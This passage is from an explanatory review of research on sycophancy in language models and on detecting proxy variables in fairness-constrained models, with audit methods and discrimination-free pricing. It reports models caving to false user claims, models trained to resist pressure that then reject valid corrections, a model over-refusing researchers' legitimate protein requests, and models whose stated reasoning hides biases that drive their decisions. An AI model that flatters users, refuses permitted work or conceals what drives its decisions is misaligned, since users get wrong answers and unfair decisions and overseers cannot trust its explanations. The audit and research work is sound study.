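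The gap did not appear consistently elsewhere. On EX-FEVER, the rate of updating from neutral notes fell more than the rate of updating from the user's notes in all three models that had learned to resist pressure. On PopQA, both rates rose for Llama-3.1. Gemma showed a smaller gap in the expected direction on PopQA, where updating fell 3.4 points for neutral notes and 15.7 for the user's.

EX-FEVER is weaker counter-evidence than it looks. Before training, Llama-3.1 accepted 79.9 percent of the neutral notes and 56.4 percent of the user's on a similar set of questions. Subtracting the losses leaves about 26 and 8 percent, so acceptance fell by about two-thirds for neutral notes and nearly seven-eighths for the user's. However, the large gap on AQuA comes from one model and only 247 test questions, of which Llama-3.1 probably got about 100 wrong at first.

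### Shared components inside the model

To find out why the two behaviours change together, Ma and colleagues looked for the components of each model that drive them. They compared each component's activity with and without the user's second message, and estimated how much the difference shifted the model between the right and the wrong answer. They did this separately for pressure and evidence, then compared the most influential components in each case.

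On TruthfulQA, the top 50 neurons for yielding and the top 50 for updating shared 32 to 45 neurons, depending on the model. Across all datasets, the overlap ranged from 38 to 90 percent, compared with less than 0.03 percent expected by chance. Pressure and evidence also moved the activations in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.40 to 0.84.

Both measurements compare a conversation that has a second message with one that has none, so some of the overlap may come from components that respond to any follow-up. The cosine figures are especially doubtful. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, found a cosine of 0.785 between related directions but withdrew the measurement after shuffled labels gave values of 0.6 to 0.9.

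There is also evidence that models represent agreeing with a user who is wrong separately from agreeing with one who is right. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) found that the directions for the two were similar in a model's early layers but almost unrelated by layer 25, with a cosine of about 0.07. A model may therefore have some information about who is right and still fail to use it. Behaviours can also be separate even when they share components. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) distinguished three forms of sycophancy perfectly from a model's activations, although the three relied on largely the same attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between words.

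Attempts to edit out sycophancy have still tended to affect agreement with correct statements too. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found that a direction meant to capture sycophancy captured agreement in general. The model was sycophantic 93 percent of the time under casual prompts and 5 percent of the time under neutral ones. Even under neutral prompts, where there was hardly any sycophancy to remove, steering against that direction cut the model's agreement with correct statements by 30 percent.

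Ma and colleagues tried to avoid this by removing from each direction the part it shared with the other. The number of settings that improved updating without increasing yielding rose from five to ten out of 36, but the gains were small.

### Claims from people other than the user

If a model defers to anyone who makes a claim, sycophancy is less about pleasing the user than its name suggests. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested this on GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They took multiple-choice questions that a model answered correctly, added a sentence endorsing a wrong option, and varied who said it.

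The models followed experts, textbooks and lookup tool results far more often than they followed the user, and they followed the user somewhat more often than an unnamed third party. When the user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source. Models followed the user's false claim about as often when told that only a private grader would read the reply as when the user would see it. This suggests that they treat the claim as evidence and that politeness alone doesn't explain the behavior.

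In the next test, the model had first answered half of the questions wrong, and the claim added to those questions was correct. Opus 5 adopted 21 percent of the user's suggestions, which looks much less sycophantic than Sonnet 5's 78 percent, but it also adopted only 27 percent when the suggestions came from a source described as reliable. Sonnet 5 adopted 98 percent of that source's suggestions. A model that always recognised the truth would have adopted half. Even if Opus 5 never accepted a false claim from the source, it must have rejected at least 23 of every 50 valid corrections. Sonnet 5 had the opposite problem, because it accepted nearly every suggestion, including false ones.

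Differences between two models can have many causes, so Shapira and colleagues also intervened on individual models. They used system prompts that warned only about users and, for two open models, also steered the activations. The more an intervention reduced a model's adoption of the user's claims, the more it reduced adoption of the reliable source's claims. The correlation between the two reductions was 0.87 for the four commercial models and 0.90 for the open ones.

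Finally, they removed 1,000 of the billions of weights in Llama-3.1-8B, which they chose using only examples of the model giving in to users. On new questions with familiar wording, the share of answers the model changed under the user's influence fell from 57.4 to 37.5 percent. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size had no effect. The table shows, in log-odds, how far a correct claim moved the model towards the right answer when its first answer was wrong.

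| Who made the correct claim | Before removing weights | After |
|---|---|---|
| user | 5.91 | 2.95 |
| reliable source | 6.14 | 2.86 |

The edit roughly halved the effect of a correct claim in both cases, although the researchers chose the weights without using any examples of reliable sources. The model's general abilities barely changed. When the researchers repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, 39 percent of the chosen weights were the same. Two selections based on different samples of sycophantic examples shared about 85 percent of their weights, so the two behaviours overlap but are not identical.

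A model that learns to demand reasons may learn a further proxy, accepting anything phrased as a reason. Llama-3.1 gave way about 90 percent of the time when users pushed back with messages that sounded like reasons but contained no real argument, such as saying that the wording ruled out the other options. Removing the weights lowered this to between 55 and 59 percent, and the system prompts had much less effect.

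### Time to reconsider

Shapira and colleagues asked the models to answer with only a letter. Lee's experiments suggest that this format can make yielding and updating seem more closely linked than they are.

Lee tested three Qwen3 models and OLMo-2 7B on multiple-choice questions. After each answer the user said, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model could then write a reply before giving its final answer. Lee varied the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in that reply.

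| Model and test | Reply limit (tokens) | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, general knowledge | 96 | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, general knowledge | 1,024 | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, general knowledge | 96 | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, general knowledge | 1,024 | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, school science | 96 | 3.6% | 21.3% | −0.1 |
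| Qwen3-4B, school science | 1,024 | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 |

When the Qwen3 models could reason before answering, they corrected far more of their mistakes, while the share of right answers they abandoned changed much less. The user's objection included no evidence and only prompted the models to check their work, so these corrections aren't rational updating as Ma and colleagues define it. A model trained to ignore objections without evidence would lose this benefit.

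Whether an objection helps on balance depends on how often the model was right to begin with. Let a be its initial accuracy, k the share of right answers it abandons and c the share of wrong answers it corrects. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × k

The change is positive when the model's accuracy, a, is below c / (c + k), because a more accurate model has more correct answers to lose by reconsidering. For Qwen3-4B with long replies on general knowledge, that threshold is 76 percent, and its accuracy was 66 percent.

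Lee's user objects to every answer, but real users presumably object more often when the model is wrong. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and users dispute 10 percent of the right answers and 60 percent of the wrong ones. They then dispute 90 right answers and 60 wrong ones, so the model was right in only 60 percent of the disputed cases. That is well below the threshold of 76 percent, so the model would gain from reconsidering disputed answers even though its overall accuracy is 90 percent. A model that learns to ignore disagreement loses this evidence of its mistakes.

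Lee also tested whether one internal signal governs both behaviours. Lee trained a simple classifier on the model's activations to predict which wrong answers the model would correct, then used it to predict which right answers the model would abandon. When replies were short, adding the classifier's score to the model's confidence improved these predictions in all three models tested, but it added nothing when replies were long. The same activations were available in both cases, so the difference must have come from what the model wrote before its final answer.

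These results weaken the claim that less sycophancy always means less updating, but they don't refute it. Lee didn't train any model against sycophancy, and ran most of the steering experiments without letting the model reason first. In one of those experiments, steering Qwen3-4B reduced caving from 6.1 percent to zero but also cut corrections from 13.8 to 1.5 percent. Nobody has yet shown whether a model trained to resist pressure would keep its ability to correct itself if it could reason during training.

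### Valid corrections from unsure users

The closest evidence comes from *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2025), which describes a training method called SMART. The method generates many lines of reasoning for each question and scores each step by how much it reduces uncertainty about the correct answer. It then uses reinforcement learning to make the model favour reasoning that scores well and reaches the correct answer.

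To check for overcorrection, Beigi and colleagues took 1,000 questions that the models had answered wrongly. They added a sentence in which the user suggested the correct answer but said they weren't sure, and counted how often the models accepted it.

| Method | LLaMA2-7B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| prompt to think step by step | 75.2% | 60.9% | 73.3% |
| fine-tuning to disagree with wrong users | 35.2% | 27.4% | 46.7% |
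| SMART | 72.1% | 64.8% | 79.6% |

The models fine-tuned to disagree rejected most of the valid corrections. Beigi and colleagues don't report how often the models accepted them before fine-tuning, so the table can't show how much of the rejection the fine-tuning caused. The closest substitute is prompting the models to think step by step, which leaves their weights unchanged. Acceptance was 27 to 40 points lower with fine-tuning than with this prompt.

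The user in this test offers no evidence and admits to being unsure, so the model must rely on its own knowledge to decide whether to agree. A model that accepted every suggestion would score perfectly here but fail badly when users are wrong, so results on misleading suggestions are also essential. When users put wrong information in their questions, Qwen2.5 answered 11.5 percent correctly without help, 7.5 percent when told to think step by step, 21.6 percent after the fine-tuning and 50.3 percent with SMART. SMART did well on both tests, which suggests that a model can learn to assess a claim instead of reacting to the fact that a user made it.

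### Stubbornness or distrust of users

A model that rejects valid corrections may have learned to distrust users, or it may have become reluctant to change its mind for anyone. Only in the first case would it be treating disagreement or "I think" as a proxy for the user being wrong. The test by Beigi and colleagues can't distinguish the two cases, because every correction comes from the user.

To separate general stubbornness from a penalty on user opinions, an experiment can present the same evidence in a neutral voice and as the user's opinion, both before and after training. General stubbornness should reduce acceptance of both versions by a similar amount, while a penalty on user opinions should reduce acceptance of the user's version more. Among the training experiments described here, only those of Ma and colleagues include this comparison. They found a large gap between the two versions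 for Llama-3.1 on AQuA and no consistent pattern elsewhere.

Shapira and colleagues' results suggest that models become more stubborn in general, rather than penalising users specifically. Their prompts mentioned only users, yet models also became less willing to believe experts and textbooks. Removing weights chosen using examples of deference to users weakened the influence of a correct claim from a reliable source just as much. There is fairly good evidence that reducing sycophancy can make models stubborn, at least when the training data are one-sided or replies are short, but little evidence that it makes them penalise users specifically.

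The usual measurements could also miss such a penalty. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) points out that most sycophancy scores measure how far a model gives way to the user and treat zero as the best result. They can't show when a model moves away from an answer because the user endorsed it. Detecting this requires comparing the model's answer after an endorsement with its answer when the user expresses no opinion. Shapira and colleagues made this comparison for the two models whose weights they edited. Both still moved towards the user's answer after the edit, but less strongly, so the edit had not made them penalize an answer for being the user's.

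If a model distrusts only the words "I think", developers can add training examples in which users who say "I think" are right. In the meantime, users can avoid the problem by pasting in the evidence without comment. If the model has become stubborn in general, rewording won't help, and the training has to include good evidence from every kind of source.

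## How to detect that a model is using proxies

An auditor looking for proxies in a model first has to decide what counts as one. If every feature that carries information about the hidden variable counts, almost everything on an application form is a proxy to some degree. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists have proposed narrower definitions, but these conflict even in simple cases.

### Competing definitions

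Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, groups the definitions by whether they rely on statistics, history or intention.

The simplest statistical definition of a proxy, a feature that correlates with a protected trait, is too broad. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) gives the example of the gene variant behind sickle cell anaemia, which correlates with race even though a model that uses it to predict who will get the disease isn't using it to infer race. The legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz add the condition that the correlation with the protected trait must be the only reason the feature predicts the outcome. For example, a life insurer that may not use genetic data might know that an applicant belongs to a Facebook group for people with a genetic disease. Membership is a proxy because it predicts claims only by revealing the disease. Under this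 definition, a postcode in a lending model is not a proxy for race, because postcodes also reflect wealth and income, which predict repayment whatever the borrower's race.

One definition from computer science also requires the feature and the trait to predict each other. In a gym with separate changing rooms for men and women, the room someone uses is then a proxy for sex, but their locker isn't, because you can't tell which locker someone has from their sex. Another definition requires the trait to cause the feature. Tschantz's counterexample is an employer who wants to avoid workers with high medical costs and asks applicants whether they would collect shopping carts. Good health explains both the willingness to collect carts and the low medical costs, so neither causes the other, but willingness is still a useful proxy for low costs.

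The philosopher Gabrielle Johnson instead defines a feature as a proxy if past discrimination explains why it picks out the people it does. By this definition, postcodes are proxies for race, but the Facebook group isn't a proxy for genetic disease, because people with such a disease would seek each other's support in any society.

The test in US constitutional law is intention. In 1979 the Supreme Court considered a Massachusetts law that gave veterans a lifetime preference for state jobs, at a time when about 98 percent of veterans were men. The Court held that this was not sex discrimination unless the legislature had adopted the law because of its effect on women, not merely in spite of it. By this standard a model contains almost no proxies, because nobody deliberately chose its features to exclude a group. A blind classifier with a parity target is a harder case, because its developer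 intends to change how many women succeed but leaves the choice of features to the training process.

Hellman thinks that each definition describes a real use of the word "proxy" and that the word alone can't settle which is right. The useful question is when we should treat a decision based on the feature as if it were based on the protected trait. That depends on what discrimination is and why the law protects some traits. If discriminating means acting for a certain reason, only deliberate use of a feature counts, but if it means that the trait causes the worse treatment, any of the definitions could be right.

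Hellman takes the causal view and adds that using the feature must carry a similar meaning to using the trait. Marking down graduates of Wellesley, a women's college, is about as demeaning as marking down women, so attendance there is a proxy for sex. By this standard, a preference for first-generation students is not a proxy for race, even if a college adopted it to admit more black and Latino students, though the Justice Department took the opposite position in its 2025 guidance. Choir singing would probably not be a proxy for sex either, although it determines who gets a job in the invented firm.

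A law review article, *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, argues that no formal property makes a variable a proxy for race, so courts and programmers make a political choice when they list proxies. It cites the case of Bhagat Singh Thind, an Indian immigrant. In 1920 an Oregon court ruled that he was entitled to US citizenship, although the law restricted naturalisation to white people and people of African descent. On the government's appeal, the appeals court asked the Supreme Court whether a "high-caste Hindu" born in Amritsar was white. Caste, religion and birthplace were evidence of race in that case, and a programmer today might remove them from a dataset as proxies for race.

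Auditors can do useful work without resolving this dispute, because Tschantz breaks the definitions into relationships that can be measured separately. Capacity is how well a feature reveals the hidden variable, use is whether changing the feature changes the decision, and impact is whether the decisions end up associated with the hidden variable. An auditor can also test whether use of the feature causes that impact. Capacity alone proves little, because an auditor who tries enough features and subpopulations will find some correlation almost everywhere, which Tschantz calls proxy fishing.

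### Decisions before and after the target

The most direct test is to train a model on the same data with and without the target, then examine the people whose outcomes changed. In the invented firm, requiring equal rates for men and women while hiding sex changes 28 decisions. The 14 applicants who gain places had all sung in a choir, and none of the 14 who lose places had. Lipton and colleagues found a similar but weaker pattern among the real applicants whose outcomes changed in their admissions test.

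A trait can be more common among the people a firm favors even if the firm doesn't use it as a proxy. Suppose the firm can see sex and sets separate cutoffs for men and women, so that ten men who score 4 lose their places to ten women who score 3. If two of the men and eight of the women had sung in a choir, singing seems to matter even though the rule ignores it. To find out whether the firm is rewarding singing instead, the auditor has to compare people of the same sex with the same score. With separate cutoffs, the firm rejects all ten men who score 4, whereas a rule that rewards singing would lead it to reject the eight who never sang and hire the two who did.

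This test requires a version of the model without the target, which outsiders rarely have. It also requires an estimate of how much decisions vary by chance, because two training runs on the same data produce slightly different models. When Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, retrained an image classifier from a different random starting point, about 7 percent of its decisions changed. If adding a target changes 8 percent of decisions, the auditor can't learn much from who was affected. The test will also miss proxies that entered the model through biased labels if they influence both versions equally.

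### Reordering within groups

An auditor who has only the final decisions can look for within-group reordering by ranking the members of each group by merit, then counting the pairs in which the less qualified person got in and the better qualified one didn't. The choir rule produces 36 such pairs among the women and 36 among the men, while the single cutoff and the separate cutoffs produce none.

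The weak point is the measure of merit. If that measure comes from biased records, a rule that corrects the bias will appear to reorder people. Retraining also shuffles applicants close to the cutoff, so some reversed pairs will appear by chance. And if the features reveal everyone's group perfectly, the count of reversed pairs will be zero even though the model relies on proxies, because the rule then works exactly like a separate cutoff for each group.

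For chatbots, experts could rank legitimate requests, rather than applicants, by how much harm an answer might do. GPT-5.5 showed the same kind of reversal when it refused researchers' requests about human proteins slightly more often than requests about serious pathogens.

### How strongly a feature reveals the group

Neither of these tests identifies the features responsible. Lenders often screen features one at a time, commonly by measuring each feature's correlation with race or sex across all applicants. This can miss a feature that reveals an applicant's race or sex only at certain values. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) proposes a test that looks for the most revealing value instead. Sharma works at Upstart, an AI-based lending marketplace that funded the research and has patent applications pending on some of the methods.

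For a feature with a few possible values, the auditor calculates the share of people at each value who belong to the group and takes the highest. For a numerical feature, the auditor first divides the range into regions, such as ten regions with equal numbers of people. Regions with too few people give false alarms. With one person per region, for example, the highest share is always 100 percent.

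The feature fails if the highest share reaches a threshold, which depends on the size of the group:

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

Here π is the group's share of the population, and B is the strength of evidence the auditor requires. A region provides evidence of strength 19 if group members are 19 times as likely as other people to fall in it. With B = 19, the threshold for a group that makes up half the population is 9.5 / (0.5 + 9.5), or 0.95. For a group that makes up 3 percent, it is 0.57 / (0.97 + 0.57), or about 0.37.

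| Group's share of population | Threshold at evidence strength 19 | Evidence needed to reach a fixed threshold of 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 99% | 4.75 |
| 50% | 95% | 19 |
| 20% | 83% | 76 |
| 3% | 37% | about 614 |

A fixed threshold of 95 percent would therefore do very little to protect small groups. The auditor would notice a feature only if it were about 614 times as common in the smallest group.

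Sharma compared the test with five measures of average association on simulated data, in which the group made up 20 percent of the population. One feature strongly indicated membership, but only within a narrow range of values. The highest share was 0.86, above the threshold of 0.83, while the feature's correlation with membership was only 0.02. In a well-known US census dataset, the test flagged birth in China, India and Vietnam, although birth in the United States had a higher average association with being Asian or a Pacific Islander than birth in any of those three countries did.

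The test measures how well a trait could serve as a proxy, not whether the model uses it as one, so it can be badly wrong in the cases that matter here. In the invented firm, 80 percent of women and 20 percent of men have sung in a choir, so singing is evidence of strength 4 that someone is a woman. Singers are 80 percent women, well below the 95 percent threshold that corresponds to strength 19. Singing would therefore pass the test at that threshold, even though it determines every change that the target causes. The firm would catch it only by lowering the required strength to 4 or less. Sharma leaves that choice to the organisation and used a strength of 3 in one example.

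### Adjusting a feature instead of removing it

When a feature fails a proxy test, lenders usually drop it and lose its predictive value. Sharma offers an alternative, the feature adjuster. For example, length of credit history helps predict repayment but can also reveal age. A lender could cap the longest histories so that they no longer single out older borrowers.

The feature adjuster learns a more flexible correction. It is a small model that takes a person's other features and calculates a number to add to the problematic one. Training minimises

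(highest share of group members in any region)² + λ × (average squared correction)

The developer chooses λ, and a smaller value allows larger corrections. Because the true highest share changes in jumps, training uses a smooth approximation of it. The adjuster needs people's group membership during training but not afterwards, so it is itself a disparate learning process.

Sharma tested it on 2018 Californian census data, in a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. Among people without a high-school diploma, 29 percent belonged to the census category "some other race", compared with about 12 percent of people overall. That was just over the threshold at strength 3. One version of the adjuster reduced the highest share to 16 percent and kept about three-quarters of what education added to the model's AUC. Adding enough random noise for a similar reduction eliminated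 that contribution.

The adjuster's correction depends only on the other features, and the final model receives those features along with the adjusted one. A flexible enough model could therefore calculate the correction, subtract it and recover the original feature exactly. This may partly explain why so little predictive value is lost. Sharma acknowledges the general problem that several features can each pass the test and still reveal the group when combined.

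### Probing the model's internal state

A probe can detect such combinations because it uses what the model has computed from all its inputs. The auditor records the model's activations for many inputs, then trains a simple classifier to predict the hidden variable from those activations. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain information about the hidden variable.

Lohaus and colleagues trained neural networks to classify photographs of celebrities, for example by whether the person was smiling. During training, they penalised differences between two groups in how often the network predicted "yes". They used 12 penalty strengths for each of 72 combinations of a task and a protected attribute. The networks did not receive the attribute as a separate input.

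In 71 of the 72 combinations, the attribute tended to become easier to recover as the penalty grew stronger, and the trend was statistically significant in 62. When the task was to predict whether people had been labelled attractive and the protected attribute was gender, the probe's accuracy rose by more than eight percentage points, to 98 percent. Only the strength of the target varied, so this is good evidence that the target made the networks detect gender. This comparison is also the best one for distinguishing the effect of an outcome target from shortcut learning.

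A network can encode gender without using it to make decisions, so Lohaus and colleagues also tested whether the constrained networks used it. They could imitate each one with a weighted sum of an ordinary network's score and a gender detector's output. The imitation agreed with the constrained network about as well as a retrained copy did. The researchers then replaced the detector's output for each person with a typical value for the other gender. This changed up to 30 percent of decisions in the most constrained networks, compared with 7 percent from retraining alone. In smile recognition, where the penalty had narrowed the gap between the groups only from 15 to 10 percentage points, too few decisions changed to draw a conclusion.

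Lohaus and colleagues argue that such networks in effect set different cutoffs for men and women, which a 1991 amendment to Title VII forbids for employment tests. But they swapped gender only in the imitation, not the original network, and gender is far easier to tell from a face than from most job applications. The researchers don't expect the same result from methods that train a network to discard information about the group.

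This study did not include language models. Researchers with access to a language model's activations can probe it too, but they should repeat the analysis with shuffled labels. Lee had to withdraw a measurement of sycophancy after shuffled labels gave similar values. A stronger method is to edit the activations and see whether the model's decisions change, as Karvonen and Marks did with race and gender.

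### Counterfactual pairs

Most auditors can't see inside a commercial model, but they can test it with counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of inputs that differ in only one feature. If the decisions differ more often in one direction than the other across many pairs, the feature influences the model's decisions. The résumé tests that changed only a name or a college used this method.

Someone has to think of a feature before testing whether a model uses it. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated this step in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looking for influences that a model's written reasoning doesn't mention.

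1. A program sorts the inputs for a task, such as loan applications, into ten clusters and picks three from each. A language model reads these 30 inputs and proposes features that might affect decisions.
2. Another model rewrites many inputs in two versions, one that strengthens the feature and one that weakens or removes it. A judge model discards features whose rewrites change something else as well. This removed 42 percent of the candidates.
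3. The model under test decides on both versions and explains its reasoning.
4. The program counts the pairs in which the decision flipped. It drops a feature if the reasoning cites it as a justification in more than 30 percent of those pairs.
5. A statistical test compares the flips in each direction, with a stricter standard when there are more candidate features. The program starts with a small sample and adds inputs only for features that still look promising, which saves about a third of the cost.

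Suppose that 60 of 1,000 pairs flip, 45 in favour of the feature and 15 against it, so the feature raises the acceptance rate by 3 percentage points. If the feature had no influence, the flips should split about evenly, and a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 10,000 tries. With 50 candidate features, the significance threshold is 0.05/50, or one in 1,000, so this feature would count as an influence.

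The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Task | Inputs | Main influences found |
|---|---|---|
| hiring | 1,336 | five models favoured women, five favoured black applicants, one favoured Spanish speakers |
| loans | 2,500 | five favoured women, three favoured proficient English, two favoured a formal tone |
| university admissions | 1,500 | four favoured minority applicants, three favoured women |

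The effects ranged from 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 points more often for applicants from minority religions. In one pair of applications, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one and an acceptable risk in the other, and it didn't cite religion in either explanation.

Arcuschin and colleagues tested the method by instructing a model to be biased. The search found 34 of the 40 biases that the model was told to conceal, and correctly filtered out all 40 that it was told to state openly. Real biases are harder to find, because the search can test only the features that the first model proposes. Only 67 percent of the reported effects had 95 percent confidence intervals that excluded zero, so an auditor should confirm the smaller effects on new inputs.

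An auditor looking for proxies should also leave out the filter in step 4, because an influence affects the applicant the same way whether or not it is mentioned in the model's reasoning. The filter removed many influences for Grok 4.1 Fast because its reasoning often mentioned applicants' demographics.

Counterfactual pairs show that a feature affects decisions, but not why. A model might use English proficiency as a proxy for national origin, or as a sign of a carefully prepared application. One way to find out is to state the applicant's national origin in both versions. If English matters only as a clue to origin, its effect should largely disappear. This check is less reliable for race and gender, because training may have taught the model to behave differently whenever a prompt mentions them.

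An effect in a finished model does not show that an outcome target caused it. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B with a related model without its reasoning training, and found the same number of unmentioned biases in loan decisions, although the biases differed. Comparing a model's unmentioned biases before and after anti-bias training would be more informative here.

### Audits that guess people's race

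Several of these tests require the auditor to know each person's group. US lenders usually can't ask borrowers their race, so auditors guess it from names and addresses. Regulators relied on such guesses in their 2013 case against Ally Bank over car loans, and Colorado's draft rules for insurers also provide for them.

The standard method estimates a person's race from their surname and neighbourhood. Suppose 40 percent of people with a certain surname are black and 60 percent are white, and a person with that surname lives in a neighbourhood that contains four times as large a share of the country's black population as of its white population. Multiplying the odds of 40 to 60 by four gives 160 to 60, or about a 73 percent chance that the person is black. A newer version also uses first names. Many auditors then assign each person to the most likely group and analyse the result as if it were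 fact.

In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) tested this on 1.85 million voters in North Carolina, where people state their race when they register. They matched each voter to the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same zip code. The table shows how many more dollars a month each group would pay than white voters.

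| Group | Stated race | Expected from mixing alone | Guessed race | Stated race, with controls | Guessed race, with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 | 1.74 | 2.27 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 | 1.08 | 1.14 |
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 | 1.18 | 1.18 |

The controls are age, sex, and the income, poverty and unemployment of the zip code.

Wrong guesses about race mix the groups together, which should shrink the measured gaps. Of the voters whom the method labelled black, 74 percent had described themselves as black and 22 percent as white. If each person paid the average for their stated race, the people labelled black would pay $2.08 more than voters who described themselves as white. The people labelled white would pay $0.37 more than that same group, because 11 percent of them are black and some belong to other groups. The gap between the two labels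 would be $1.71, about a third less than the true gap of $2.66.

The measured gap was instead $3.42, because the errors aren't random. The method relies partly on addresses, so it tends to label black people in mostly white areas as white, and white people in mostly black areas as black. The label therefore partly reflects the neighbourhood, which also affects insurance premiums. Xin and colleagues found that the errors were still correlated with premiums after they controlled for income, poverty and unemployment. An audit with guessed race can therefore hide a real gap or exaggerate it, and the auditor can't tell which from the guesses alone.

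Guessed race causes a further problem for Sharma's test. Suppose the guesses give true members of a group a score of 0.9 and everyone else 0.1. In a region where 95 percent of people belong to the group, the average score is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.86, so a feature that should fail at a threshold of 0.95 passes. An auditor who knows the average scores from a sample with true labels can lower the threshold to match. But this correction doesn't work when the feature under test helped to produce the guess, such as when an auditor uses race guessed from zip codes to test how well zip codes reveal race.

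Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, offer a partial remedy for auditors who know how often their guesses about group membership are wrong. They multiply the average error of a model's predictions for a group by the group's share of the population. They prove that the true value of this product exceeds the value calculated from the guesses by at most the guesses' error rate. Suppose a group makes up 20 percent of the population, the value calculated from the guesses is 0.01, and 4 percent of the guesses are wrong. Even with so few wrong guesses, the true value could be as high as 0.05, which would mean the model's predictions for that group are off by 25 percentage points on average.

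Xin and colleagues recommend treating such audits as a first check, not a measurement of discrimination. Where the law allows it, a trusted third party could hold people's self-reported race and run the tests without sharing it with the insurer. Studies of language models have a similar weakness when researchers infer a writer's dialect from the text, as Sap and colleagues did. Counterfactual pairs avoid this weakness because the auditor writes the cue and doesn't have to infer it.

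### A procedure for language models

An auditor could combine these tests as follows.

1. Write down the hidden variable and the outcome target, and collect inputs for which the hidden variable is known. For refusals, these could be requests from verified professionals. For sycophancy, they could be disputes with a known right answer.
2. Obtain versions of the model trained on the same data with and without the target, and ideally with several strengths of it. An outsider can instead add and remove an instruction in the prompt, but this tests only the instruction.
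3. List candidate proxies. Look for traits shared by the inputs whose outcomes changed, run an automated search, and ask people who know the field, such as malware analysts or speakers of the dialect.
4. Write counterfactual pairs for each candidate, check by hand that nothing else differs, and run every pair several times on each version. If naming a certain college raises the interview rate by 2 points without the target and 7 points with it, the target accounts for 5 points.
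5. Where possible, repeat the pairs with the hidden variable stated, to see whether the feature still matters. For sycophancy, use the two-turn test of Ma and colleagues, which separates users who are right from users who are wrong.
6. Report who is worse off within each group, including the people the target was meant to help, because equal averages can hide within-group reordering.
7. If the model's internals are available, probe for the hidden variable in each version, then edit it out and count how many decisions change.

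## Designs that avoid punishing proxies

Yang and Dobbie (2020) show in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* why deleting proxies rarely works. They examined the kinds of facts that US risk-assessment tools use to predict whether a defendant will miss a court date, such as age, past convictions and the current charge. In records from New York City, all of these facts were correlated with race, so a court that deleted everything correlated with race would have nothing left to predict with.

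Other designs keep the features and change how the model learns from them, what information it gets about each person, or how the target is defined. Group-specific thresholds are still the most accurate choice where the law lets a decision maker use group membership openly. The alternatives matter when the law forbids this or when nobody knows the hidden variable.

### Averaging over the variable

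If developers leave a useful variable out of training, other features absorb its effect. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a way to prevent this. The developer trains the model with the variable included, so that each feature's weight reflects only what that feature itself predicts. When the model assesses a person, it uses the variable's population average instead of that person's own value.

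Actuaries have developed the same idea for insurance. In *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022), Lindholm, Richman and colleagues compare two prices. Let x be a customer's permitted features, d the protected variable, and μ(x, d) the expected claim given both.

variable left out: μ(x) = Σ μ(x, d) × P(d | x)

variable averaged out: μ*(x) = Σ μ(x, d) × P(d)

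Both formulas average the expected claims over every possible d, but with different weights. P(d | x) is the probability that a customer with features x belongs to group d, so a model without d in effect infers the group from x. P(d) is the same for every customer, so using it as the weight removes this inference. Karvonen and Marks did something similar inside language models when they moved every applicant's representation to the midpoint between two races.

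In an invented example by Yang and Dobbie, 40 of 50 black defendants and 15 of 50 white defendants have a criminal record. A model trained with race predicts a 4 percent risk that a white defendant with no record will miss a court date. It adds 54 percentage points for a record and 33 for being black.

Of the 55 people with a record, 73 percent are black. A model trained without race therefore adds 73 percent of the 33 points, or 24 points, to each person with a record. Only 22 percent of the people without a record are black, so it adds 7 points to each of them. Averaging instead adds half of the 33 points to everyone.

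| Treatment of race | Risk without a record | Risk with a record | Gap between black and white averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| used directly | white 4%, black 37% | white 58%, black 91% | 60 points |
| left out | 11% | 82% | 35 points |
| averaged out | 20% | 74% | 27 points |

When race is left out, a record raises the predicted risk by 71 points, 17 of which come from its value as a clue to race. Averaging brings the increase back to 54. A gap of 27 points remains because black defendants in the example are more likely to have a record, and a record still raises the predicted risk.

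Averaging can't guarantee equal outcomes because it contains no target for them. It would change nothing in the invented firm, where sex does not help predict merit once an applicant's score is known. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) points out that in this situation averaging gives the same result as leaving the variable out. The firm would still hire more men than women. If it then required equal hiring rates without using sex, the model would again give weight to choir singing.

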